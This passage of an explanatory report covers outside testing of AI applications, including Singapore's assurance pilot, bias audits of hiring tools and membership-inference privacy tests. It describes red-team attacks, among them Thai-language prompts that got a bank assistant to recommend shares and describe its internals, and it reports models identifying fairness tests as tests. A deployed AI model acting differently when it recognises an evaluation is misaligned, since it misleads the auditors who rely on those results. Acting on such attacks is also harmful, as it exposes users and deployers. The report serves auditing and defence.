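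Existing company channels mostly serve security. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy asks researchers to notify the company before they publish a vulnerability so they can coordinate timing. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, though safety and misuse researchers can apply to a separate programme. A journalist who wants to publish a comparison of how several hiring tools treat women needs a channel that does not depend on being selected by one of the tools' developers.

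### What outsiders cannot establish

Outsiders usually see only what goes into a system and what comes out. If the retailer invites fewer of the invented women to interview, the cause could be the tool, the recruiters or a rule that the retailer added. Bogen points out that a system can also pass a statistical test for bias and still rely on stereotypes. Outsiders can rarely test a product before its release, and they may not notice when an update makes their findings obsolete.

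Companies often reply that such tests misrepresent real use. After the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Amazon objected that the researchers had tested its facial analysis feature, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than its facial recognition feature, which matches a face to an identity. It also said they had not used the latest version. The first objection makes the results weaker evidence about police searches for suspects, but it does not excuse high error rates in a feature Amazon was selling. The second would be more persuasive if companies let outsiders identify and test each version.

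A test with invented applicants can show that the retailer's hiring process can treat women unfairly, but not how many real women it has turned away.

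## How outside testers examined 17 working applications in Singapore

Testers who have a company's cooperation can ask for its records, question its staff and sometimes look inside the system. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot offers detailed evidence of what this work involves. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, the pilot began in February 2025, the firms ran their tests in March and April, and the organisers presented the lessons in May.

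### The rules and the participants

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the pilot's five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video).
- It had to be in use or intended for use, not just an experiment.
- The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not checks on whether a company followed procedures.
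- The testers had to examine the application, not only the model underneath.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

These rules made the pilot almost the opposite of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which focuses on how a company manages AI. The last rule kept companies from testing their own products, but none covered who should pay the tester.

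The AI Verify Foundation counts nine applications in full use, seven open to a limited group of users and one still in testing. Ten were for specialist staff, two for all of an organisation's staff, and five for customers or the public. Most did several jobs. Fifteen summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), 12 extracted data from free text and ten held conversations. Only three used AI agents. The group included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant, a scam checker and a tool for screening job candidates.

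Twelve applications had a "human in the loop", a person who took part in the normal process and could catch a mistake. People also played a large part in the other five, but outside the application's immediate workflow. The rules called for tests of the technology, so the pilot offers little evidence about how often these people notice mistakes.

About half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The Foundation calls all 17 organisations whose applications were tested "deployers", but five of them had built products for business clients to use. All had volunteered, so they may have been more careful than other companies.

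### One application from start to finish

To design a test, the tester and the deployer have to choose which risk to examine, what to measure, which inputs to use and who or what will judge the outputs. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, made these choices with SoftServe, a digital consulting company.

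The hospital's application reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue the doctor removed. A language model picks out eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths in the bowel). It then follows American medical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination. The hospital wanted to eventually use the application widely without a person checking every summary.

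The main risks were that the application would get a fact wrong or give advice that departed from the guidelines. The hospital had been scoring summaries with a popular open-source tool, but didn't know how well those scores matched an expert's judgement.

A general completeness score may give every claim in a report equal weight, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps could be useless even if the rest is good. SoftServe therefore also checked whether the application got each of the eight facts right and, separately, whether it made the right recommendation.

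The hospital supplied about 100 past reports as test data, with the patients' identities removed. Its medical experts had recorded the correct answers for each one. The hospital also changed the application's prompt slightly to make the model list the eight facts in a fixed format that a program could read. This made the test possible, but SoftServe therefore examined a slightly different application from the one the hospital had built. The change may have been harmless, but Roy and colleagues' résumé experiment showed that the format of an answer can affect its content.

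Most of the judging fell to short computer programs that applied fixed rules. SoftServe wrote the medical guidelines as a set of these rules, so that a program could work out which recommendation followed from any set of facts. It then planned four checks on the application:

- Do the facts match those that the experts recorded?
- Does the recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
- Are the facts consistent with one another? If the application finds no adenomas, a type of polyp, it should not give a size for the largest one.
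- Does the recommendation follow from the facts that the application extracted, even if those facts are wrong?

These checks help locate a mistake. Suppose the application recommends another examination in ten years and the experts recommend three. If the application overlooked a large polyp, it might have applied the guidelines correctly to the wrong facts, and the hospital would need to improve how the application reads reports. If it had all the facts right, the mistake would be in how it applied the guidelines.

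SoftServe found that the application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several facts point to the same recommendation. A tester who checked only the recommendation would have counted these cases as successes, but the same mistake could harm another patient whose recommendation depended on that fact.

The test itself had weaknesses. SoftServe's rules left out some unusual cases, and it had to postpone checking the experts' answers for consistency until after the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation also notes that an LLM extracted facts as part of the evaluation, so the test relied partly on the kind of technology it was meant to check. The two teams thought 100 reports were too few to reflect the variety of real ones, but getting busy doctors to label more reports after every change to the prompt would be difficult.

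Familiar measures can also have more than one definition. Testers often score an answer's "faithfulness" to its source documents, which can mean that the documents support the answer or only that they don't contradict it. If a staff chatbot promises free parking and the company handbook never mentions parking, the answer passes only under the second, looser definition. The Foundation advises having an expert on the subject approve the exact definition.

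### Four kinds of test data

The hospital's past reports are an example of application-specific data, which a tester collects or creates for one application. Verify AI created artificial data to test an insurer's road safety chatbot by having a language model write questions from the document the chatbot uses. This is quick, but the document answers most questions written this way, so they may not show what the chatbot does when the document has no answer.

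In the pilot, benchmarks were useful for testing general risks such as toxic content. For example, AIDX ran content safety benchmarks on a health chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. But benchmarks didn't help testers check whether an application had correctly reported what was in a company's own files.

Red-teaming tests an application with hostile inputs. AIDX wrote attacks that exploited religious, racial and cultural sensitivities in Malaysia and used them on a customer service chatbot from the company Fourtitude. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal assistant reveal confidential intellectual property. The assistant had no outside users, but a dishonest employee could have tried the same thing.

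Simulation tests an application with unusual but non-malicious inputs. Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant to test how it handled them.

Changi Airport used both red-teaming and simulation to test AskMax, a chatbot that answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. PRISM Eval, a firm from Paris, tested the chatbot's safety under attack (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Guardrails AI invented different types of passenger and used a language model to generate large numbers of questions they might ask. It looked for false answers, toxic content and refusals to answer reasonable questions. Measuring refusals matters because a chatbot that refused almost everything would resist attacks well but be useless to passengers.

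Many testers combined several kinds of test data. The AI Verify Foundation writes that application-specific data was the most common choice, but its chart shows nine applications using it and ten using simulation. Seven used red-teaming. A mislabeled bar, presumably for benchmarks, shows five.

Testers most often used human reviewers and LLM judges to assess the outputs. They used one for 14 applications and the other for 13, but the Foundation's text and table differ on which was which. Fixed rules like SoftServe's were the next most common method, used for nine or ten applications.

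### What the deployers chose to test

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and the testers then examined some of them. The Foundation's chart gives these totals:

| Risk | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or internal rules for the particular use | 9 |
| Harmful or inappropriate content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
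| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

The chart also marks some high-priority risks that nobody tested during the pilot.

The emphasis on accuracy makes sense for applications that mainly summarise documents and look things up. The low figures for bias and data disclosure reflect only what the deployers chose to test, and don't measure how common these problems were. A bank's customers might have ranked the disclosure of their data higher than the bank did. This supports the complaint that commissioned tests follow the client's concerns, even when the tester is competent and honest.

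The pilot included one hiring tool, from the Taiwanese company MIND Interview. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) reports that the testing firm Fairly AI created artificial candidates who differed in sex, race or both. The firm then calculated impact ratios, as auditors do in New York.

### What made the work difficult

Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Many of the applications did work that nobody had automated before, so there were few past examples of good and bad results. Where records existed, someone often had to add the correct answers or remove personal details. Records of real use would have helped, but they were not an option during the pilot.

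Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a similar problem in a later test of LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. Artificial questions generated by a general-purpose tool may not reflect that a newer court decision has replaced an older one. A small change in the wording of a legal question can also change the correct answer, so a carelessly worded test might mark a right answer wrong.

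Five applications had problems with the connection through which testers sent requests, such as limits on access or slow responses. AI Verify Foundation (2025) concludes from Synapxe's health chatbot that stable, standardised connections make testing easier to run and expand. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy and security concerns also limited testers' access to data, the application's instructions and sometimes the application itself.

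For four applications, the testers lacked a detailed record, or trace, of the steps between the input and the answer. Without a trace, a tester can see that a chatbot gave the wrong answer but not whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. In another four cases, the testers needed more time with experts than they could easily get.

Three applications gave different answers to the same input, so their test results were hard to repeat. The Foundation lists this as a difficulty for testers, but it is also a finding about reliability. If a bank's chatbot gives two customers different answers to the same question, the bank should want to know how often this happens.

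Ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about their methods. The Foundation took this into account when it wrote its report, so other testers can learn the general approach but may not be able to repeat the tests.

### How much work it took

Many of the tests took the tester and deployer a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The hospital and SoftServe together needed about 30 hours, while a few other pairs needed hundreds. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, but PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or even hundreds of thousands.

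The number of test cases is a poor guide to the amount of work, because most of the effort goes into deciding what to test and how. In comments published by the AI Verify Foundation, Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a firm in the pilot, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" and said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

The Sandbox, the pilot's successor, provides more detailed figures. AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes how AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives emotional support to young people, mainly aged 7 to 17. AIDX spent about 20 days on the work, but only three running tests. The rest went to understanding the product and planning (five days), extracting requirements from official guidance (five), setting up the tests (two), and analysing the results and writing the report (five).

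Hiring tools took longer to test. JobStreet, a job site owned by SEEK, has a feature that tells job seekers how well they match a vacancy. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, AIDX spent 40 working days testing it and SEEK spent four. At eight hours a day, their combined time comes to about 350 hours, several times the usual figure for the pilot.

The other hiring tool, SAVOS, scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat. Its developer, impress.ai, spent about 100 hours on the test, and the testing firm Asenion, formerly Fairly AI, spent about 120. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* reports that the work lasted four months, partly because impress.ai had not designed the product for outside testing. Test software could not connect directly to the product's main feature, which was available only to logged-in users, so the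 two companies had to write extra software before they could test it on a large scale. They can reuse that software for later versions, so part of the work should not have to be repeated.

None of these figures is a price, because some firms worked for free and the pilot's participants did not report their computing costs consistently. The AI Verify Foundation thought those costs were probably small, but the pilot and most of its tests were short. According to the JobStreet case study, costs can rise quickly when a language model has to process many test cases.

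### The missing results

IMDA and the Foundation wanted to learn how deployers thought about risk and how testers designed their tests, and did not ask to see the test results. As a result, nobody outside each pair of companies knows how well its application did. The pilot therefore cannot show how many of the 17 applications did well, how many faults the outside testers found that the deployers had missed, whether the deployers fixed them, or whether any application became safer.

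The Foundation also did not publish a comparison of two firms' results from the same test. Participants wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system, which suggests that they could not yet rely on testers to agree. The evidence is also limited because most of the published lessons come from testing firms and their clients. The testers sell specialist skill, so they have a financial interest in calling it essential, though they may well be right.

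The Sandbox has filled only a small part of this gap. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 more tests. Results are still confidential by default, but some case studies now describe specific failures.

AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* is the most open of these. Jingjai is an assistant that tells staff at KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, about insurance and other benefits. Vulcan tested it for 11 threats, using 29 attack techniques in four forms of language (English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in the Roman alphabet), which made 1,276 test cases. Vulcan wrote them all and needed no data from KBTG, which avoided the pilot's most common problem.

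Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, although the sample was small. Jingjai was supposed to give facts, not advice, but when Vulcan asked it in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message about the best shares to buy, it named specific shares. It also began to describe its internal workings when asked in romanised Thai. It handled well-known sensitive subjects, such as insults to the monarchy, well. But it showed bias against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok, which a standard English benchmark could easily have missed.

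Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often overall, but Vulcan found that Jingjai often didn't understand the questions. In the AI Verify Foundation's case study of JobStreet, AIDX similarly warns that a crash or an overly slow response can be mistaken for a safeguard blocking a harmful request. In both cases, a tester who counted every failed attack as a success for the application would make it seem safer than it is.

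These details are useful to other testers, but the Jingjai case study gives no success rates for the attacks, so readers can't tell whether the investment advice was a rare or common fault. It also doesn't report whether KBTG fixed the faults.

Later testers also paid more attention to privacy. Testers checked Jingjai, MangaChat, JobStreet, SAVOS and LawNet AI for some kind of data leak. This may be partly because the organisers, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, had listed inappropriate data disclosure among the subjects on which they wanted new evidence.

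The two hiring cases include more work on bias than most of the pilot, but neither gives the results. For JobStreet, AIDX produced about 5,000 artificial profiles. It took the same candidate and changed details that suggested race, gender or sexuality, a privileged way of speaking, or a prestigious employer or education. It also reworded each profile in several ways to separate bias from the model's sensitivity to wording. It did not test for bias by age, disability, nationality or marital status.

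AIDX also did not test an earlier part of JobStreet's system, which decides which candidates count as "validated" and can therefore see the feature. If that part excluded some groups unfairly, AIDX's test would not have detected it. SEEK ran the profiles through its own system and sent AIDX the outputs. This protected SEEK's system, but AIDX had to trust its client to run the test correctly and hand over all the outputs.

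For SAVOS, Asenion calculated impact ratios using the method in New York's Local Law 144. It used artificial résumés, including a set that matched the make-up of Singapore's population. It also attacked the chat interviewer, and stopped testing each type of risk after one attack succeeded. Stopping after one success is a sensible way to decide whether a product is ready for release, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

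According to the case study, impress.ai has since trained its whole organisation in AI risks and now considers those risks when planning new features. The case study does not give the impact ratios, which an employer covered by Local Law 144 would have to publish.

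## What a bias audit can show

Auditors of hiring tools rely heavily on the impact ratio. New York requires it, and Asenion used it to test SAVOS in Singapore. The ratio is easy to calculate once an auditor has the data, but it can look alarming by chance or reassuring despite a serious problem.

### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and the hiring tool selects 120 of the men and 21 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio, which for the women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70.

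That is below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators have commonly used. *Null Compliance* describes this "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb that justifies a closer look. It doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select staff. New York took its calculation method from those guidelines but left out the threshold.

The threshold has lost much of its official backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, approved a rule withdrawing them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable under Title VII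 for practices with a discriminatory effect, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* points out.

New York's calculation doesn't depend on the threshold, but the city's rule takes its race and sex categories from a form on which companies reported the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission has voted to stop collecting this information. The city may need to write the categories into its own rule.

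### Small groups and chance

The women's ratio of 0.70 is well below four-fifths, but it could be due to chance. The tool selected 141 of all 500 applicants, or 28.2%. If it treated men and women alike, their selection rates would still differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(0.282 × 0.718 × (1/400 + 1/100)), or about 5 percentage points. The actual gap of 9 points is about 1.8 times as large. Statisticians usually require this number, called z, to be at least 1.96 before they consider a result significant at the 5% level. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

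With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be about 5.7 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. An auditor who reports only the ratio leaves out whether chance could plausibly explain it. In the smaller sample, selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

The non-significant result also does not show that the tool is unbiased. If the tool really favoured men by 9 points, a test with 400 men and 100 women would produce a significant result less than half the time.

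In a large sample, the ratio can look acceptable even when chance could hardly explain the gap. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but 500 fewer women go forward. The ratio also looks better when a tool selects almost everyone. A tool that passes 99% of men and 95% of women has a ratio of 0.96, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example that shows how unstable the figures for small groups can be. Among the example's 2,571 applicants, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selects seven of the 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90.

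### Tools that produce scores

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, New York's auditors find the median score of all applicants and calculate the share of each group that scored above it. They use these shares, which the rule calls scoring rates, in place of selection rates.

An auditor can compare the shares of men and women who score above the median without knowing which score would get someone an interview, but that cutoff is often what matters most. Suppose the tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the retailer then interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 16 are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is only 0.25. An auditor who knows how many people the retailer interviews should therefore also compare the groups at that cutoff.

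### What New York's calculation leaves out

An auditor who leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data must explain why and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers could calculate the ratio. But a percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is too small. In an audit of 100,000 people, a group of 1,900 could be left out even though it is large enough to study. In another of the city's examples, with only 168 applicants, groups of four exceed 2%. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median and two of the four women do, so a difference of one person gives the men a ratio of 1.00 and the women 0.67.

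In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the audit firm Eticas argues that the exclusion removes some of the groups that the law aims to protect. Eticas also reports that the mix of people in some published audits suggested that the data did not come from New York, and it recommends using only local data from the previous 12 months.

The ratios also leave out applicants who don't give their race or sex. The city's larger example has 250 of them. Among applicants who gave their race, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their ratio is 0.84. If 50 of the 250 were also Black and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be about 0.75. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures to help readers judge such gaps, none of which requires an organisation to collect more demographic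 data.

The calculation leaves out accuracy as well as age and disability. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, so it could do well in a bias audit and still be useless to the retailer.

Another problem can arise when a developer pools records from several employers that use the same tool in different ways. NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone who scores above five and another that requires at least nine. The invented figures below show what can happen when an auditor combines such employers' records.

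| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 119 of 400 (29.75%) | 1.08 |

Women do much worse than men at each employer but slightly better in the pooled figures, because most women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hurt employers. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* warns that employers who publish an audit that pools too much data may find it hard to object when someone else analyses their data in the same way.

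The same thing can happen within one organisation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. On shortlists, however, the ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. New York's rule would require an auditor to examine the stage where an employer uses the tool, but not to break the results down by pay or hours.

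### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Even with a bigger sample and better records, the auditor would still have to decide what to measure. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the retailer. In group A, 50 would do the job well, but in group B only 20 would, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. The tool recommends 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

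Although the error rates are equal, the tool's recommendations are right less often for group B than for group A. In group A it recommends 40 good applicants and 10 unsuitable ones, so 80% of its recommendations are right. In group B it recommends 16 of each, so only half are right. A recruiter could reasonably start to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B.

The developer could fix this by making the tool stricter with group B, so that it recommends the same 16 good applicants but only four unsuitable ones. Then 80% of recommendations would be right in both groups. This is a simple version of calibration, which means that a score or recommendation is equally trustworthy for every group. But the error rates would no longer be equal, because an unsuitable applicant would have a 20% chance of a recommendation in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

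| | Group A | Group B with equal error rates | Group B with equally trustworthy recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Recommendations that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

No cleverer design would avoid the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of recommendations that are right, and t the share of good applicants whom the tool recommends. The share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommends must then be

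p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

An audit may find that a tool recommends the same share of suitable applicants from two groups, and that the same share of its recommendations are correct in each. If the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants, the tool must then recommend a larger share of the unsuitable applicants from one group than from the other, unless it never recommends an unsuitable applicant. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument for yes-or-no predictions in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They showed that calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

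The impact ratio, another definition of fairness, can also conflict with accuracy. If groups A and B are the same size, with 50 qualified people in A and 20 in B, a perfect tool would recommend exactly those people and have a ratio of 0.40. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't show on its own that the tool made unfair mistakes.

Choosing one of these measures is a value judgement about who should bear the harm from errors. ProPublica and Northpointe judged COMPAS by different measures, and Amsterdam had to decide what fairness meant for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Auditors should state which measure they chose and why, and preferably let the people affected have a say in the choice before anyone sees the results.

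The base rates may also be wrong. An employer might judge job performance from managers' ratings, which can be biased, and it never learns how rejected applicants would have done, so auditors often lack the data to calculate error rates for hiring. They can calculate the impact ratio from only the applicants' groups and which applicants the tool selected, which makes it practical for a law that covers thousands of employers.

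### Swapping names

An impact ratio can't show why the groups' results differ. Women might have received fewer interviews because the tool reacted to their names, because it marked down career breaks, or because the men who applied had more experience. Giving the tool the same résumé under two names can show whether the name matters, if the tester rules out random variation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that changing one characteristic in this way located individual biased decisions better than group figures did, though the researchers trained the scoring models themselves and used only two datasets.

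Economists developed this method to study human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that kind of experiment with 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers asked each model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

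The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, almost the same gap as in the experiment with human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. An audit of a tool built on the 2023 model would therefore not reliably predict the tool's bias after an upgrade to a newer model.

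These averages understate how often a name affected the decision. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the answer differed between the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The average gap was only 3 points because many of the differences cancelled out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which changing the name moves individual scores without consistently helping or hurting one group. An impact ratio would miss this, but an applicant who lost an interview because of their name would still have good reason to complain.

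Names are also an imperfect signal of race. They can suggest a person's class, age or nationality, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely points to just one attribute. Testers can reduce the problem by using many names for each group, but they can't remove it.

### When the test affects the result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked whether the form of a test changes its result. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and hospital patients to five recent models. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked people in groups of four. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. When the models decided which job applicants to shortlist, the gap between Black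 and White applicants was only 0.2 points.

In some of the ranking tests, the models received one résumé under four names and ranked all four copies equal every time. The result was the same when the copies differed only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the four résumés differed in quality and the researchers varied the names across many sets. Comparing identical résumés side by side therefore reveals very little, because the candidates are plainly equal and the models can usually identify the test.

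An applicant's position in the list affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference did. The first person listed gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. An auditor who always listed the man first could mistake this order effect for bias against women.

The researchers also came close to misreading their results. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score much lower, by 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But the Black and White names in that part of the test had appeared on different résumés. When the researchers compared Black and White names on the same résumés, the difference almost disappeared.

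Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in some of the rankings to check that they could detect bias. They recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. Commercial auditors could run the same check. A finding of no bias is much more useful if the report also gives the smallest bias the test could have detected.

### Dialect and other signals

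Models may treat names fairly and still react to other signs of a person's background. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models short descriptions of people and asked questions such as whether the person was hireable. The models said yes 3 percentage points more often on average with Black names than with White names, and nearly 8 points more often with Arab names.

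Törnberg then wrote 15 short introductions in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The content was the same, but the models rated the writer hireable about 31 percentage points less often when the text was in African American Vernacular English. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and it was statistically significant in 14.

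Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of bias that people test most often and left others in place. The experiment can't prove that explanation, but it shows that a model could pass a test using only names and still penalise the way some people write. Few applicants write a résumé in dialect, so the risk is probably greater for tools that interview people by chat. A retailer might answer that some jobs require standard written English, and the auditor would then have to decide whether the job in question does.

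The test format may also affect how much bias an audit finds. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared two versions of a message than when they rated each one separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect for names, so auditors can't assume that one format always reveals more bias.

An audit's result also depends on the decision it tests. Keita and colleagues created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the signs of sex and ethnic background, and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher than those for women, although Gao and colleagues had found that most newer models favoured women for interviews. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different sets of models and Keita and colleagues included some older ones.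 The men's résumés also used words such as "decisive" where the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller experiment that separated the effects of wording and sex, the wording accounted for a large part of the gap.

### Whether these tests predict what happens in use

None of these experiments followed real applicants through an employer's hiring process, and the available evidence suggests that simple tests do not predict bias in realistic use well. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models' results on three common, simple tests of gender stereotypes with their results on more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories and English exercises. Choosing the model that seemed least biased in the simple tests was no better than choosing one at random. Results from one realistic task were also a poor guide to the others. The study did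 not cover hiring and the models are now old, but its findings are a good reason not to treat a general bias score as a prediction of bias in a particular use.

Making a test more realistic can greatly change its result. When Karvonen and Marks added employer details to their test, they found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, and Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately kept their instructions short. These two studies found small gaps, but the gaps might be larger in the retailer's own application.

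The most informative audit would therefore test that application with the retailer's own instructions and a sample of its past job applications, and compare the results with the actual selection rates. Impact ratios from artificial résumés, like Asenion's for SAVOS, depend on the qualifications the testers gave each group, so they can't replace those rates. If women's selection rate is low and swapping names changes the tool's choices, the developer has a clear fault to fix. If swapping names makes no difference, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a rule that marks down career breaks.

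## What a privacy test can show

The retailer's hiring tool could treat men and women alike and still expose applicants' home addresses. Checking its privacy means finding out whether the model memorised any of the job applications it was trained on, whether the finished software can disclose data it accesses while running, and whether the companies collect and use people's data lawfully.

Testers can test for memorisation and disclosure by running the model or application. Checking lawfulness mostly requires an auditor to read contracts and records and interview staff, because a tool gives the same answers whether or not its developer obtained the data legally.

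### Recognising a training record

Membership inference tests whether someone can tell that a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on rejected job applications, anyone who could tell that a person's résumé was in the training data would learn that an employer had turned that person down.

The test works because a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text that is new to it. The steps are:

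1. The tester collects some records that were in the training data (members) and comparable records that were not (non-members).
2. The tester measures how well the model predicts each record, usually from the probability it gives to each token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the tester may subtract the score from a reference model that never trained on the record.
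4. The tester picks a threshold and labels every record above it a member.
5. The true positive rate is the share of members that the tester labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester wrongly labels as members.

Suppose a tester tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and labels 100 of the members and one of the non-members as members. The true positive rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. The test misses nine members in ten, but its positive results are almost always right. If members were rarer, say one record in 1,000, about ten in every eleven positive results would be wrong.

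Researchers often report a single figure called the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC doesn't show how trustworthy a positive result is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA, a leading method that uses many reference models, gave much less trustworthy positive results when members were rare and the developer had taken standard steps to stop the model from memorising. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to identify a few supposedly certain members.

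### Planted records and extraction

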